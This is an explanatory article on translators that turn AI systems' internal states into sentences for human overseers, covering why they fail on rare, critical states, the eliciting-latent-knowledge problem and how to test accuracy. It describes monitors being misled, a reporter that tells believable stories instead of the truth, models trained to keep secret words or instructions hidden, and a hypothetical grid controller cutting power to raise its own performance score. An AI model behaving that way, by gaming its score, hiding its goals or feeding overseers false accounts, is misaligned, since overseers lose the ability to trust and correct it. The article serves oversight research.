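# When translators of AI internal states fail on rare, high-stakes situations

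## What a state-to-language translator does

A state-to-language translator is a learned model that turns the internal computations of another AI system into sentences so that people can oversee that system. Systems that steer robots or play games usually take in numbers and put out actions without using words, and even a system that writes text does most of its computation in numbers that never appear in the text. To stop a harmful action before it happens, an operator needs some account of what is leading the system toward it, and a translator supplies one in ordinary language. The translator's main weakness is that its training examples come mostly from ordinary operation, while the operator depends on it most in situations that seldom or never occur there.

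### From sensor reading to decision

A hypothetical neural network controls a regional power grid. It is a *policy*, a system that maps what it observes to actions. The grid's sensors send it voltages, line currents and the positions of circuit breakers. The network passes these figures through a stack of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The list a layer produces at a given moment is an *activation*, and all the activations at that moment make up the policy's *internal state*. The last layer outputs an action, such as opening a breaker to cut off one district.

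An internal state can contain too many numbers for any operator to read. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) took activations from 33 layers of OpenVLA, a model that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each layer contributed 4,096 numbers, for a total of more than 135,000 for a single position in the input. The *translator* receives a copy of the internal state and returns a sentence such as "Line 7 is close to overheating, and cutting district B will relieve it." The *overseer*, a human or a language model, reads the sentence and lets the action through, blocks it or calls for a closer look. If the internal state actually encodes a fault on line 9, an overseer who lets the action through has approved a blackout based on a reason that played no part in the decision.

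### Three designs

One family of translators answers questions about activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a language model, the decoder, to take an activation and a question and return an answer in free text. Correct answers to train on are hard to find because nobody can look up what an activation means, so they planted the content themselves. They told a language model to imagine that it was a pirate, asked it the colour of the sky, and recorded its activations. Another language model wrote a matching question and answer ("How will the assistant speak?" "Like a pirate"), and the decoder learned to produce the answer from the activations and the question. In some examples they hid the activations of the instruction itself, because the decoder could otherwise copy the instruction's words without learning to read anything deeper. The full set held 16,732 examples.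 In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended the method to more kinds of task and about 1 million examples. An activation oracle receives a prompt with activations inserted at placeholder symbols, followed by any question in plain language. Its training mixes questions about planted instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive), and a task that needs no human labels, in which it predicts the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. How well the learned mapping carries over to new material remains open, and a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists this among the technical challenges of LatentQA.

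A translator can also learn without being given any answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models as a pair. The verbalizer describes an activation (a list of numbers) in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the pair scores. This lets the researchers train on activations whose meaning nobody knows, but the score doesn't measure whether the description is true. The overseer gets a free-form description and cannot ask questions. The method is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for every activation, which makes it impractical to read every step of a long record.

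The remaining design uses a policy's recorded behaviour instead of its activations. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recorded what a policy did in many situations and fitted a decision tree, a set of branching if-then rules, to pick the same actions. To explain an action, they wrote out the rules the tree followed in that situation and had a language model turn them into an explanation. One of their test policies controlled an engineer in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. When the engineer walks east, it could be going to explore a room or to reach some rubble, and the rules about unexplored rooms and rubble indicate which. The method works on any policy whose behaviour can be recorded, but its explanations describe the tree, which only approximates the agent's real reasoning, as an earlier paper on the approach, *Explaining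 Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), acknowledges. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) adds that the method works only with "non-dense inputs", roughly a manageable list of separate facts as opposed to a raw image. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used no tree. They described 50 recorded episodes of a game-playing agent in words and had a language model summarise the agent's habits. The summary gives an overseer background on the policy but doesn't interpret what the agent is doing at the moment.

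Some questions also cannot be answered from behaviour alone. Pan and colleagues instructed a language model to play Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The model gave hints about codebreaking that fitted Alan Turing just as well. A reader that saw only the conversation could not tell which man the model was playing, but the decoder extracted more specific information about Shannon from the model's activations.

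Each of these activation readers starts as a copy of the language model it reads, so it can already write sentences and already shares that model's internal format. A translator for a grid controller can't start this way, because a copy of the controller couldn't write sentences. The nearest precedents are in chess. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) extracts concepts like those players use from a chess network's internal representations and uses them to guide a language model's commentary. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, a language model that both chooses and explains moves, and likens its approach to feeding a chess network's representations into a language model. However, a strong chess engine can check the move under discussion, and few other domains have anything comparable.

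### What makes a translation wrong

No dictionary exists for checking a translated activation, because nobody speaks both languages. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) addresses this problem for agents that learn to coordinate by sending each other lists of numbers, a code called neuralese. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection without colliding. The paper proposes that a message and a sentence mean the same thing if they produce the same belief in a listener.

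Let $x_a$ be the speaker's situation, $x_b$ the listener's, and $z$ the message. The belief that $z$ produces is a probability distribution over the situations in which the speaker might be:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$$

Bayes' rule yields this distribution from how often speakers send $z$ in each situation. The cost of replacing $z$ with a translation $z'$ is then

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, X_b)\;\|\;\beta(z', X_b)\big)\right]$$

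Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the contexts in which the messages occur. The best translation is the sentence with the smallest $q$.

Andreas and colleagues decline to call a translation right whenever the listener goes on to do the right thing, because the listener can act correctly on a false belief. In a small example, a speaker sees one of three shapes, and a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The speaker's language has a word for "hexagon", but the listener's has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. "Few" happens to make the listener pull the correct lever for the hexagon, so a translator that optimises for action will choose it, even though it gives the listener a false belief about the shape. An overseer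 who relies on such a translation approves the right action this time but learns something untrue about the policy, which will make the next decision worse.

In the driving game the two standards came apart in practice. Andreas and colleagues had a listener read a translated message and pick which of two situations the speaker had been in, so that guessing scores 0.50. For human messages put into neuralese, matching beliefs scored 0.61, against 0.45 for a conventional method that picks the likeliest counterpart. Yet the cars completed the task equally often with both, at a rate of 0.67. In the direction that matters for oversight, from neuralese into English, belief matching reached only 0.57, while two agents that shared neuralese reached 0.85. Much of what the messages carried was lost on the way. (The English-reading listener was itself a model, which agreed with real people on 77% of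 the driving judgments.)

The same standard can apply to activations. A *mistranslation* is a sentence that leads its reader to a false belief about what the internal state encodes, and it is a *confident mistranslation* if neither its wording nor any score attached to it signals doubt. The standard fits activations imperfectly because training shapes a neuralese message for a listener, whereas an activation is used only by the next layer of the same network, and some of what it encodes may have no short English equivalent.

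Because $q$ is an average, it can be low even when a translation fails in the rare context a monitor was installed to catch. Andreas and colleagues prove that if $q$ is at most $D$, a listener who makes the best use of the translation loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a translation is perfect except in one context in 10,000, where the divergence is 5. Then $q$ is 0.0005, and the guarantee limits the average loss to about 0.03, but the translation can still fail completely in that one context.

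### Misreports, mistaken policies and vague sentences

An overseer can end up misinformed, or learn nothing, for several reasons that need different fixes. The simplest is a misreport, in which the translator's sentence doesn't match what the internal state encodes. This is a fault in the translator, so the translator is what needs fixing. Anthropic gives a harmless example from a language model, in which the verbalizer attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it.

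In other cases the translator is faithful but the policy is wrong about the world. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the term *state hallucination* for a robot policy that carries on as if it had achieved something it has not. For example, the gripper closes on empty air, moves to the destination empty, and opens as if to set down an object. If the gripper makes contact with the object but it slips, that does not count as a hallucinated grasp. In simulated pick-and-place tests, at least one such event occurred in 70% of runs with OpenVLA and in 40% of runs with another robot policy, π0.5. The two policies were tested on different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

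These rates describe only behaviour. A robot that carries an empty gripper to the plate may encode "bowl in hand", or it may run through its usual movements without representing the bowl at all. Lee and colleagues found internal features that become strongly active around the hallucinated moments, which shows a difference inside the policy but doesn't establish a false belief about the bowl. A more direct test would decode the belief from the policy's activations. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict facts such as "the bowl is grasped" from OpenVLA's activations. But in successful runs the policy's belief matches the actual scene, so training on labels from those runs doesn't determine which of the two a probe will report.

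Suppose the policy's internal state encodes "bowl in hand" when the bowl is not in the hand, and the translator reports "bowl in hand". The translation is accurate because it matches what the policy encodes, even though it is false about the world. It may be especially valuable to the overseer, who can check the camera image and see the policy's mistake. A test that marks translations against the actual scene would count this one as an error and favour a translator that hides the mistake. Evaluators therefore have to establish what the policy encodes separately from what is true of the scene.

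A sentence can also be true but useless. "The controller is responding to unusual load" may be true whether the controller's action is sound or disastrous. The divergence measure distinguishes such uninformative sentences from false ones. If the internal state singles out one power line among eight and the sentence leaves all eight equally likely, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1. If the sentence rules out the correct line, the divergence is infinite.

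A translator can make its claims more likely to be true by making them vaguer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizer's claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than its claims about details. Zhang and colleagues had an expert grade 20 explanations of search-and-rescue agents that were exploring with a long-term goal. Of these, 18 identified the agent's strategy, but only 5 identified its specific goal. Admoni and colleagues faced the same trade-off when choosing one of ten summaries of the same agent. The summaries closest to the average of the ten were the most general and those farthest from it were the most detailed, so they chose the fifth closest. For a monitor, the right level of detail depends on the decision the overseer has to make. A sentence is specific enough if its content would be different when the overseer should block the action.

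### The power-grid example in numbers

Suppose the grid controller passes through 1,000,000 states over some period, and all but 100 are ordinary. Those 100 are *critical states*, in which a wrong decision by the overseer would be very harmful. For example, approving the wrong breaker could start a chain of line failures across the region. They are also *rare states*, of a kind that never occurred in the translator's training data. A state can have one property without the other, since an odd pattern of demand on a public holiday is rare but harmless, and a routine weekly switching operation can be critical. The 100 states in this example have both, which is the hard case.

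The translator is right on 99% of the ordinary states and 60% of the critical ones. A translation is right if it gives the overseer a true belief about the controller's internal state that is specific enough to act on, even if the controller itself is mistaken about the grid. The translator is wrong on 9,999 ordinary states, where a mistake typically leads to a needless check or a small inefficiency, and on 40 critical ones. These figures are all invented. In a real system, the 60% would be the figure to question, because developers with no critical states in their training data have had no occasion to measure it.

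## Finding where the translator is likely to fail

A developer who cannot yet measure a translator's accuracy on critical states can still predict, before any test, which states it may mistranslate and what error to expect in each. A translator trained on too few examples of a fault may produce an arbitrary sentence, while one that defaults to describing what controllers usually do will produce a plausible but false one.

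### Rare, novel and critical

Whether a state is rare or critical depends on the situation. A third property, novelty, depends on the policy's internal state. A state is *novel* if the policy's activations are *off-distribution*, meaning unlike those in the translator's training data.

A situation can be rare, novel or critical without being the other two. A partial solar eclipse is rare, but the grid controller may process the loss of solar power much as it would on a cloudy day, and little is at stake if reserves are ready. An ordinary Monday morning becomes novel when engineers retrain the controller, because the new network may encode the same morning in different numbers. The weekly switching operation is critical even though the translator has processed it hundreds of times. A developer who searched only for rare situations would find the eclipse and miss the other two.

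All three tend to occur together in emergencies. Operators work to avoid dangerous conditions on the grid, so few records of them exist. When several lines fail at once, the sensor readings also leave their usual range and push the controller's activations away from anything in the translator's training data.

### What an average loss leaves out

Training adjusts a translator to reduce its average *loss*, a number that grows as its outputs move away from the correct ones. A chess system shows how the average works for a policy that doesn't use language. Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, connected the chess engine Lc0 to a language model. A small network, the bridge, turns 1,024 numbers from the engine's second-to-last layer into 32 inputs that the language model can process like words. In the first stage of training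 only the bridge changes, and it learns to make the language model name the engine's chosen move. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,\pi(s))\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log p\big(\pi(s)\mid z_s, \text{prompt}\big)\right]$$

where $s$ is a position, $\pi(s)$ is the engine's move, $z_s$ stands for the 32 inputs, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of positions from games the engine played against itself. Because $\mathbb{E}$ averages over $\mathcal{D}$, each type of position counts in proportion to how often it arises in those games. A type that never arises there doesn't count at all.

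Suppose a grid translator's training data does include critical states, at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the loss is 5 on those and 0.1 on ordinary ones. Learning to translate every critical state as well as an ordinary one would lower the average loss by 0.00049. Cutting the loss on ordinary states by half a per cent, from 0.1 to 0.0995, would lower it by about as much. If each training step uses 32 states, only about one step in 300 includes a critical state.

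Developers can counteract this by giving critical states extra weight, which helps with a fault that appears 20 times in the records. If a fault never appears, there is nothing to weight, and the translator's output depends on how well its learning from other states carries over.

### A limit on the error in unfamiliar states

Learning theory offers a partial answer to how far such learning can carry over. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a classifier's error under conditions that differ from its training. Their result covers yes-or-no answers, so consider a translator that answers only the question "Does this state encode a line fault?" Let the source $S$ be the ordinary states and the target $T$ the unfamiliar ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ that the training method could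 have chosen satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(U_S, U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of source and target states on which $h$ is wrong.
- $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the divergence between two samples of unlabelled states, $U_S$ and $U_T$. Any two classifiers in the set $\mathcal{H}$ of possible choices disagree on some share of each sample. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares.
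- The square root allows for sampling error. Each sample holds $m'$ states, and $d$ measures how flexible $\mathcal{H}$ is: it is the largest number of states that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. Wherever $h$ is wrong on the target, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these errors and half the divergence gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

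A developer can estimate the divergence without any labels by training a suitable classifier to tell the two samples apart. If it missorts 20% of each sample, the divergence is $2(1-0.4)=1.2$. For a translator with a 1% error rate on ordinary states, the bound on its error rate on unfamiliar states is then 61% before the last two terms are added, which is already worse than a coin toss. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 100 states in each sample, the sampling term alone is about 41, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 60 million states in each sample. For a translator of realistic size, the formula is useful mainly for identifying which quantities matter.

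The actual error may be far below the limit, so a high limit doesn't mean the translator will fail. Even when the limit is low, the translator may still fail on some target states, because the limit applies only to their average error. The most serious problem is that nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without correct answers for some target states.

Better algorithms do not remove the need for those answers. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs a case in which source and target states alternate along a line, and the correct answer is "no" for every source state and "yes" for every target state. The two sets lie so close together that their divergence is almost zero, and each is trivial to classify alone. But if a classifier can only choose one cut-off on the line, fitting the source perfectly makes it wrong on nearly all of the target.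 The example is artificial, but it shows that an unfamiliar state can closely resemble ordinary ones and still need the opposite translation. The paper proves that, without labelled target states, no algorithm can guarantee success unless the two sets are similar and one classifier does well on both. It also shows that giving extra weight to the source states that best match the target can help in one task and do great damage in another with identical training data.

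### Two reporters that agree wherever humans can check

Correct answers for unfamiliar states are hard to get because someone must first know what those states encode. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines what a translator learns when people can label only the states they understand. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false image. To forecast that image correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in its internal state. The developers therefore train a reporter to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

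Two different reporters would pass this training perfectly. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor's internal state encodes. The *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. In every training case the person's belief is correct, so the two give the same answers. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, in which case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people labeling the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

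In the grid, a human simulator would report what an engineer would conclude from the control-room displays. If a stuck sensor made line 9 look healthy, the simulator would call it healthy even if the controller had detected the fault from neighbouring readings. More data from ordinary operation would not expose the problem, because engineers are right about ordinary states.

One proposal is to get labels from people who know more than the observer. For example, someone could tamper with the camera in ways that would fool colleagues and then label those cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues accept that this rules out a translator that imitates a casual observer, but they argue that training could still produce one that imitates the most careful observer possible. Such a translator would miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows.

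Another reply is to make training favour the direct translator. Simulating a person seems to require a complete model of human reasoning, whereas translation needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours, so a penalty on complexity might favour translation. Christiano and colleagues object that the mapping becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of a person stays the same size. They are more hopeful about a penalty on computing time, because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and they could not rule out that this would succeed with some dataset. A further proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter can get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers for choosing among stories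 that a person would believe.

The complexity argument has a further weakness for the translators in use today. A translator that starts as a language model has already learned from human text what people tend to say about a situation, so training does not have to build the most complex part of a human simulator.

The training data do not rule out a human simulator, but this does not establish that training will produce one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler version of the question. The researchers fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then checked whether simple classifiers could still recover the right answers from the activations. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5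 is guessing). The best method closed 89% of the AUROC gap between contexts in which a model answered truthfully and those in which it did not. On questions harder than any used to train the classifier, it closed 75%. So a classifier trained on easy questions can still track a model's knowledge on harder ones, though less completely. This offers only limited reassurance about full translators, because the researchers could still answer the harder questions themselves, and a simple classifier has little capacity to simulate a person.

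### Filling gaps with the usual story

A language model can also mistranslate by describing what normally happens, without simulating any particular observer. Suppose the grid controller opens a breaker for routine balancing 99 times for every time it opens one to isolate a fault. In a familiar state that encodes a fault, the activations might favour the fault explanation by 10,000 to 1, which outweighs the prior odds. In an unfamiliar state that also encodes a fault, the translator may extract much weaker evidence, say 10 to 1. The odds are then 9.9 to 1 in favour of routine balancing, so the translator wrongly reports routine balancing with 91% confidence.

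Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of error in their search-and-rescue experiments, with a translator that reads behaviour instead of activations. They scripted the agents, so they knew the true purpose of every move. A *Search* agent explores every room first, and a *Rescue* agent clears rubble or treats victims as it finds them. The researchers picked ambiguous states, where both kinds of agent would make the same move now but different moves next. GPT-4 then explained the move from one of three inputs: a decision path (the rules the fitted decision tree had followed), a sample of the agent's recorded situations and actions, or no information about its behaviour. An expert checked 20 explanations for each combination and marked whether they identified the agent's strategy, its type of goal (such as rubble or an unexplored room) and its exact goal.

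| Agent's behaviour | Information about behaviour | Strategy correct | Type of goal correct | Exact goal correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Decision path | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Rescue | Recorded actions | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Rescue | None | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Search | Decision path | 90% | 80% | 35% |
| Search | Recorded actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Search | None | 0% | 5% | 0% |

GPT-4's default explanation was that agents on a rescue mission were trying to rescue someone, so it looked competent on Rescue agents but was wrong about almost every Search agent. When it had no information about an agent's behaviour, it should have answered that either explanation was possible. Adding the agent's recorded actions did not change this default, even though the actions came from the agent's own policy. Only adding the decision path changed it, and even then GPT-4 usually failed to identify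 a Search agent's exact goal.

Samples of 20 are small, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for 18 correct out of 20 runs from about 68% to 99%, and for 0 out of 20 from 0% to 17%. The age of the language models is a bigger limitation. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the paper's other comparisons used GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling. A current model might make better use of the recorded actions, or indicate that two explanations fit.

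A third kind of agent, called *Fixed*, is the closest to what a monitor has to catch. These agents ignored rubble, victims and unexplored rooms and walked a set route, as a broken policy might. GPT-4 identified this strategy in 80% of cases when given a decision path, 5% when given recorded actions and none when given no information. With recorded actions, it predicted 65% of the agents' next moves but never identified the reason for them. A developer who judged the translator by whether its readers could predict the next action would have missed the failure.

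Translators that receive activations can also guess from the situation what the policy is probably doing, instead of reading the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information? (2025)* tested whether methods that put language-model activations into words need the activations. On existing evaluations, the methods did not seem to provide anything beyond what a language model could get from the monitored model's input text. A translator can therefore score well by guessing, because the guess is usually right in ordinary states, and its score doesn't show how much it reads from the activations.

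### Missing words and shared failures

Sometimes the translator has no accurate sentence available. A grid controller might track a slow pattern of power swings across 40 substations for which engineers have no name. The translator has to use the nearest familiar phrase, such as "unusual load". Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*. Some mismatches are harmless. If a predictor records what is at every point in space, a simple rule can still determine whether the diamond is in the vault. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy internal concepts that match no human abstraction. Such a concept can be active every day, so a search for rare situations won't find it.

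The chess system gives some evidence that text leaves out useful information. Harini S I and colleagues trained one version that received the engine's assessment only as text, a list of the top moves with their probabilities and estimated values. Another version received the same text plus the engine's activations, and it earned higher rewards on all six chess tasks. The text-only version hardly improved during training on game commentary and on judging how interesting a puzzle is. The results suggest that this text format omits something useful, which a longer or better description might include. The researchers go further and conclude that the engine's knowledge cannot be put into words faithfully, which the experiment doesn't establish.

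A translator and a policy can also fail together, because the translator takes its input from the policy. If a corrupted sensor feed disrupts the controller's activations, the translator has to interpret activations unlike any it has processed before, just when the controller is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the controller is wrong in 1 state in 1,000 and the translator in 1 in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 state in 100,000. But if 80% of the controller's errors came from strange inputs on which the translator is wrong half the time, both would be wrong in about 40 states in 100,000. The overseer would then have a false account of the controller's reasoning in about 40% of the cases where the controller needed correcting.

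The risk of failure is greatest when the controller's activations no longer follow the patterns on which the translator trained. A strange input does not always cause this. The controller may instead form a clear but false belief, such as "line 9 is healthy", which the translator can report accurately.

### When rarity does no harm

The opposing view is that a translator with broad enough training learns a general skill, and that most rare states combine familiar parts. If the controller encodes the failures of line 7 and line 9 separately, a translator that can read each may be able to read both at once, even if the lines have never failed together. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues provide evidence for such transfer in language models. They recovered facts that fine-tuning had added to a model, although they had never been trained on a fine-tuned model's activations. The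 chess system provides some support outside language. Harini S I and colleagues tested it on grandmaster games, games under time pressure and games between players of unequal strength, and report that it generalised where models trained for a single task collapsed.

Given these results, we shouldn't assume that a translator will fail on a state just because it is rare, but they don't show that it will succeed in an emergency. The chess tests changed who was playing and under what conditions, while the rules and pieces stayed the same. They also measured performance at chess tasks rather than whether sentences matched what the engine encoded. Translators can also fail on common states. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles could become worse at naming the concept that was always present in their training. Rarity is a reason to test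 a state, and there is more reason to suspect failure when one of the other mechanisms also applies.

### Drawing up the list

Training data is a poor place to start the list, because it lacks the states of most interest. Incident reports, near misses, planned equipment changes and engineers' own analyses of what could go wrong are better sources. For each candidate state, the developer can write down the default sentence, meaning what a language model would say if it knew the general situation but had no access to the activations. Running the language model without activations produces such sentences directly. A state belongs near the top if its default sentence would lead the overseer to approve a harmful action. For the hypothetical grid controller, the first entries might look like this:

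| State | Reason for suspicion | Default sentence |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker feeds false readings that engineers would accept | Nobody can label the state correctly | "Line 7 is close to overheating." |
| The controller cuts off a district to improve its own performance score | The usual story assumes that it is protecting the grid | "Cutting district B prevents an overload." |
| Power swings build up slowly across 40 substations | Engineers have no word for the pattern | "The controller is responding to unusual load." |
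| Two substations send readings with the wrong time stamps | The input disrupts controller and translator together | "Power is shifting normally between substations." |
| The controller is in its first week after retraining | Familiar situations produce unfamiliar activations | "This is a routine morning adjustment." |

The list should include a few common, harmless states as controls. If the translator fails on those too, rarity is not the cause, and collecting more emergency data won't fix the problem.

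## Measuring accuracy on rare states

Developers can use a list of suspect states to decide where to look, but they need a test to measure how often the translator fails there. For the grid translator, sampling states from normal operation and counting the correct translations would miss almost all of the failures on rare states.

The translator gets 989,901 of the 999,900 ordinary states right and 60 of the 100 critical ones, so its overall accuracy is 98.996%. That figure would be 99.000% if it translated critical states as well as ordinary ones, and 98.990% if it got every critical state wrong. A larger sample doesn't help much. It would take about 25 million states, each with a known correct translation, to shrink the margin of error to the size of the gap between 98.996% and 99.000%.

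A useful test therefore measures rare states apart from ordinary ones:

1. Choose categories of rare state from the list, and write down what a correct translation has to tell the overseer in each.
2. Obtain cases with a known correct translation, by planting a fact in the policy, simulating a situation or keeping a whole category out of the translator's training data.
3. Repeat the test with the activations removed or swapped, to find out whether the translator uses them.
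4. Report the cases and errors in each category separately.
5. Retrain the translator on its failures, keep at least one category unseen, and repeat the whole test.

### How many cases a category needs

Suppose the translator's true error rate in a category is $p$, and the evaluator tests $n$ independent cases. The chance of seeing no errors at all is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, the evaluator needs a sample so large that a translator with a 1% error rate would get through it without an error at most 5% of the time:

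$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

To show with 95% confidence that a translator's error rate on rare states is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 cases without an error, or 473 if there is one error. At the same confidence level, 30 error-free cases show only that the error rate is below about 10%.

Showing that a translator is bad takes far fewer cases than showing that one is good. The grid translator is wrong on 40% of critical states, so testing six of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one error. A developer with little time learns more by testing six cases in every category than by testing 299 in a single category.

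The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and simulated emergencies often are not. Suppose 300 cases come from ten simulated storms, 30 snapshots from each, and errors within a storm have a correlation of 0.5. The sample then carries about as much information as $300/(1+29\times0.5)\approx 19$ independent cases. If all 300 translations are correct, the error rate could still be about 15%.

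Collecting 299 critical states from ordinary operation would require letting 299 real emergencies happen. Only 1 in 10,000 states is critical, so someone would then have to find the 299 among about 3 million states and work out the correct translation of each.

### Creating emergencies on purpose

Evaluators avoid waiting for rare states to occur by simulating faults, replaying recorded near misses or searching a simulator for inputs that cause trouble. This makes rare states common in the test, so the raw score no longer describes normal operation. If an evaluator tests 1,000 ordinary and 300 critical states, the grid translator gets 990 of the ordinary states and 180 of the critical ones right. Its overall score is 90%, but that figure depends on the mix of states the evaluator chose.

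The correction is to weight each case by how much more or less often it occurs in reality than in the test:

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $p(s_i)$ is the natural probability of state $s_i$, $q(s_i)$ is its probability in the test, and $c_i$ is 1 if the translation is correct and 0 if not. With the true proportions, the estimate returns to 98.996%. But if the simulator can never produce some kind of state, $q$ is zero for that kind and weighting can't correct for the missing cases.

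A bias that is harder to correct can arise within a category. Suppose the translator is right on 90% of emergencies with clean sensor readings and 30% of those with corrupted readings. If real emergencies are half clean and half corrupted, its accuracy is 60%. Testing it in a simulator that corrupts the readings in only a tenth of emergencies would give 84%. Weighting could correct this too, but it requires knowing the true split, which is hard to estimate from so few real emergencies. It is safer to treat clean and corrupted readings as separate categories and publish both figures.

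A search for the translator's mistakes is biased on purpose. If it finds 50, the developer can study them but still doesn't know how common such mistakes are.

### Cases with a known answer

A simulator records what is wrong with the grid but not what the controller encodes. One way to find out is to simulate pairs of situations that differ in a single fact, such as whether the fault is on line 7 or line 9, and keep the pairs in which the controller acts differently. Its internal state must encode the difference in those pairs. Pairs in which it acts the same belong in a separate test, because the controller may not encode the fault, and a translator that reports no fault may then be right.

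Another way is to plant the fact in the policy by training a copy of the controller to protect one district at the expense of the others, then asking the translator which district the copy favours. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on language models in this way. The oracles' training set had 600,000 examples of word prediction, 336,000 yes-or-no questions drawn from seven datasets and 64,000 questions about planted instructions. The training activations came from the original models, but the tests used fine-tuned copies, so the oracles had to interpret models that had changed. A translator would face a similar problem in the grid controller's first week after retraining.

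The four main tests were these:

- *Taboo.* Twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had to name the word.
- *User gender.* Other copies learned to answer as if the user were a man, or a woman, and to deny knowing which. The oracle had to say which.
- *Secret side constraint.* Copies of Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow an encoded instruction in their prompt and keep it secret. The oracle had to state the instruction.
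- *Harmful specialities.* Six models learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. The oracle described the difference between the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model on a harmless prompt. An auditing agent used its descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had been about.

The oracles matched or beat earlier activation-reading methods on all four tests. They named the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method, and the secret instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. On the last test, both the oracle and the earlier method scored 2 out of 5, which meant identifying the subject of the training without noticing that the advice was harmful. Five of the six models hardly misbehaved outside their speciality, so there was little more to find. Another approach beat the oracles only on the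 secret instruction test, by prompting the model to reveal the instruction.

These results show transfer to unfamiliar models, but a monitor's users depend on absolute accuracy, and an oracle that is wrong about the Taboo word 79% of the time would usually mislead them. The test conditions were also easier than those in an emergency. For the three secret-keeping tests, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions per task and kept the one that worked better on validation prompts. An operator facing a new kind of fault has no validation prompts to help choose a question.

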